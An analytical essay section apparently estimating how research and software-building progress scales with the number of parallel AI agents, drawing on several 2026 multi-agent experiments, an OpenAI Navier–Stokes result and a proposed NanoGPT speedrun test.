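The clearest measurements come from robotics. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each coding agent controlled one two-armed robot and wrote and trained software to make it succeed at a task. The agents tried different methods in parallel and copied successful code from one another. Going from one agent and robot to eight cut the time to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, an η of 0.44. The time to learn to insert pins into holes fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, an η of at least 0.39.

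These values are for robots, agents and computing power together. η would be lower if measured against the tokens (units of text) the agents processed, because tokens increased faster than the number of agents. In larger groups, agents spent more time reading one another's work, and each robot spent less time running experiments. The times also leave out an earlier stage in which agents, with human help, built the system that resets and scores each attempt. If that stage took two hours regardless of the number of robots, η for the whole block-pushing project would be 0.27.

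Two endpoints also aren't enough to tell whether η is constant. The formula T = S + P/E fits the block-pushing times with S = 1.6 hours and predicts that 64 robots would still need about 1.6 hours, whereas a constant η of 0.44 predicts 48 minutes.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups, but on software development rather than research. Agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. For the document converter pandoc, groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed more than 30% of the tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. This gives an η of about 0.4 between 8 and 128 agents, with a wide margin of error because the checkpoints were far apart. A single agent was below 30% after two hours and reached 34% by the end of the six hours, so η from 1 to 128 agents is between 0.29 and 0.51.

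*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 past machine learning competitions, giving each agent its own graphics processor. It scored the agents by the average percentage of competitors they would have beaten.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

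Four agents reached the same score in three hours that one agent reached in 24, an η of 1.5. Going from four to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours. By our interpolation, eight agents needed about 22 hours to match the 24-hour score of four, an η of only 0.15. But the scores have standard errors of about 3.5 points, and the curves are so flat near 24 hours that 3.5 points correspond to almost a twofold difference in time. A smooth formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to all the runs gives an η of about 1.1 for going from four agents to eight. We therefore can't tell from these data whether four agents were already close to a ceiling.

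*AutoScientists* (2026) has a similar pattern, but only in a projection that assumes agents never wait for one another. Groups of 2, 4 and 9 agents would need about 26, 10 and 8 rounds of work to reach similar quality, so η is 1.4 from 2 to 4 agents and 0.28 from 4 to 9. In an actual measurement from the same project, each experiment ran 2.18 times as fast when one team trained a small language model on four processors instead of one. This gives an η of 0.56 for computing power, based on the time to finish an experiment rather than the time to reach a result.

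An η above 1 usually means that the smaller program was working badly. A single agent often settles on one approach and then stops improving, so it may take a very long time to reach a score that a group reaches quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent scored 52.0 on a machine learning task after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together scored about five points higher in six hours than one did in twelve. This is good evidence for using two agents instead of one, but not much evidence about the effect of going from 1,000 to 2,000.

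### Separate agents, teams and teams of teams

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of organizing up to 100 agents that used the same fairly small AI model. The agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included writing formal proofs and faster code for graphics processors, and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. Single large teams did better at first, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried them, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. η would be negative for a goal between those two scores.

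Splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams raised the best score on those four tasks by 8 to 30%. The teams also outscored 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. Each comparison used the same number of agents, so the differences came from how the work was organized. In Trammell's terms, dividing the agents into teams is an improvement in parallelization technology. Teams whose members chose their own work did better than teams with a manager.

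A best score that flattens as agents are added doesn't by itself imply a low η. If the scores of separate agents follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. But if the goal is a score that only one agent in a hundred reaches in a session, η is close to 1 for the first ten agents, as in Scherer's model of long shots. An experiment that stops all the agents after 12 hours and compares their scores can therefore make parallel work look less useful than it is for reaching a difficult goal.

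Sharing results can help more than adding agents. On a task to formalize a difficult proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the average team of ten scored 23.2 with a tenth of the effort. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran eight agents that could not build on earlier attempts. After 72 hours these scored 65.2, barely more than a single agent that could build on earlier attempts, which scored 63.5. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote code that ran with 1.3 to 33.9% less delay than code from agents that only shared their experience.

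The groups of software-building agents kept improving at sizes where Wang and colleagues' single teams had begun to get worse. On pandoc, the final share of tests passed rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. No central manager assigned the work. In the group of 128, agents developed a standard procedure for checking and merging one another's code, and in the largest group many specialized in merging. A large program also has many parts that different agents can build separately, whereas the tasks in the other experiment mostly needed one good solution. The software builders also used a stronger AI model, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

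The least encouraging result is on the problem closest to the test that Trammell proposes. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but did no better at improving the training of nanochat, a small language model. A single task with four agents can't show that this kind of research has a low ceiling, but language model training may be harder to divide than the problems on which groups of agents do well.

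### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest group known to have solved an open problem had about 10,000 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?*, the agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

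One agent would have needed 100 years if η is 1 over the whole range, but about five months if η is 0.4 and 23 days if η is 0.2. The result is compatible with all three, because OpenAI reported no runs with 10 or 1,000 agents. It is also a success picked from an unknown number of attempts. If similar groups spent as long on other famous problems and failed, the average effort per solution, including failures, was much higher than 100 agent-years. The agents also started from decades of published mathematics, which had reduced the work left to do.

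AI companies also use many agents in their own research. Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026 its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, research labor would have been 4.1 times what people alone supplied. With Forethought's elasticity of 0.3 for labor, software progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. If an agent's day were worth a tenth of a person's, it would be only 8% faster. OpenAI's computing power was growing at the same time and people still had to direct the agents, so the agents' running time is a poor measure of research effort.

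### A test on a small language model

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Trammell suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Programmers already compete in a "speedrun" to train it to a set quality in the shortest time, so the measure of success is clear.

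The table gives the rate of progress that three hypotheses predict, relative to one agent. λ is 0.4 in each.

| Agents | No ceiling | Ceiling at 30 agents | Ceiling at 300 agents, with better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 3.9 | 9.8 |

If progress followed the first column, a forecaster could keep using a constant λ up to at least a thousand agents. If it followed the second, most of a large group would be wasted, and calendar time would be the better unit beyond 30 agents. The experimenters would then give the agents better coordination tools and repeat the test. If the ceiling moved as far as in the third column, research on coordination could keep raising the number of useful agents, and Trammell's first or second case would be more likely. If the ceiling hardly moved, the limit would probably come from serial experiments.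 All three columns are the same at ten agents, so experiments with eight or fewer can't show which is right.

Comparing progress over a fixed period mixes crowding with the growing difficulty of the problem. Suppose λ is 1, the first improvement takes one week of an agent's work, and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before. In a week, one agent finds one improvement and seven agents find three. An analyst who ignored the growing difficulty would conclude that λ is 0.56. But seven agents reach the first improvement in a day, seven times as fast as one agent. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same training time would give η without this error.

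The speedrun's history could provide separate evidence, according to Trammell's longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. If past improvements work equally well in any order, different teams could have found them at the same time. If many help only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in sequence, and a larger group would have saved less time. This method doesn't require large groups of agents, but it can't measure duplicated work or the effort spent on coordination.

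Even a clean result would be hard to apply to the largest AI systems. Agents may draw on published speedrun records from their training data, which would make the search look easier than real research. Experiments on a tiny model are also short. If a training run takes five minutes, about 2,000 runs fit in a week, one after another, while a company whose largest runs take three months can complete only four a year. An η measured on NanoGPT would then be too high for research that depends on large runs.
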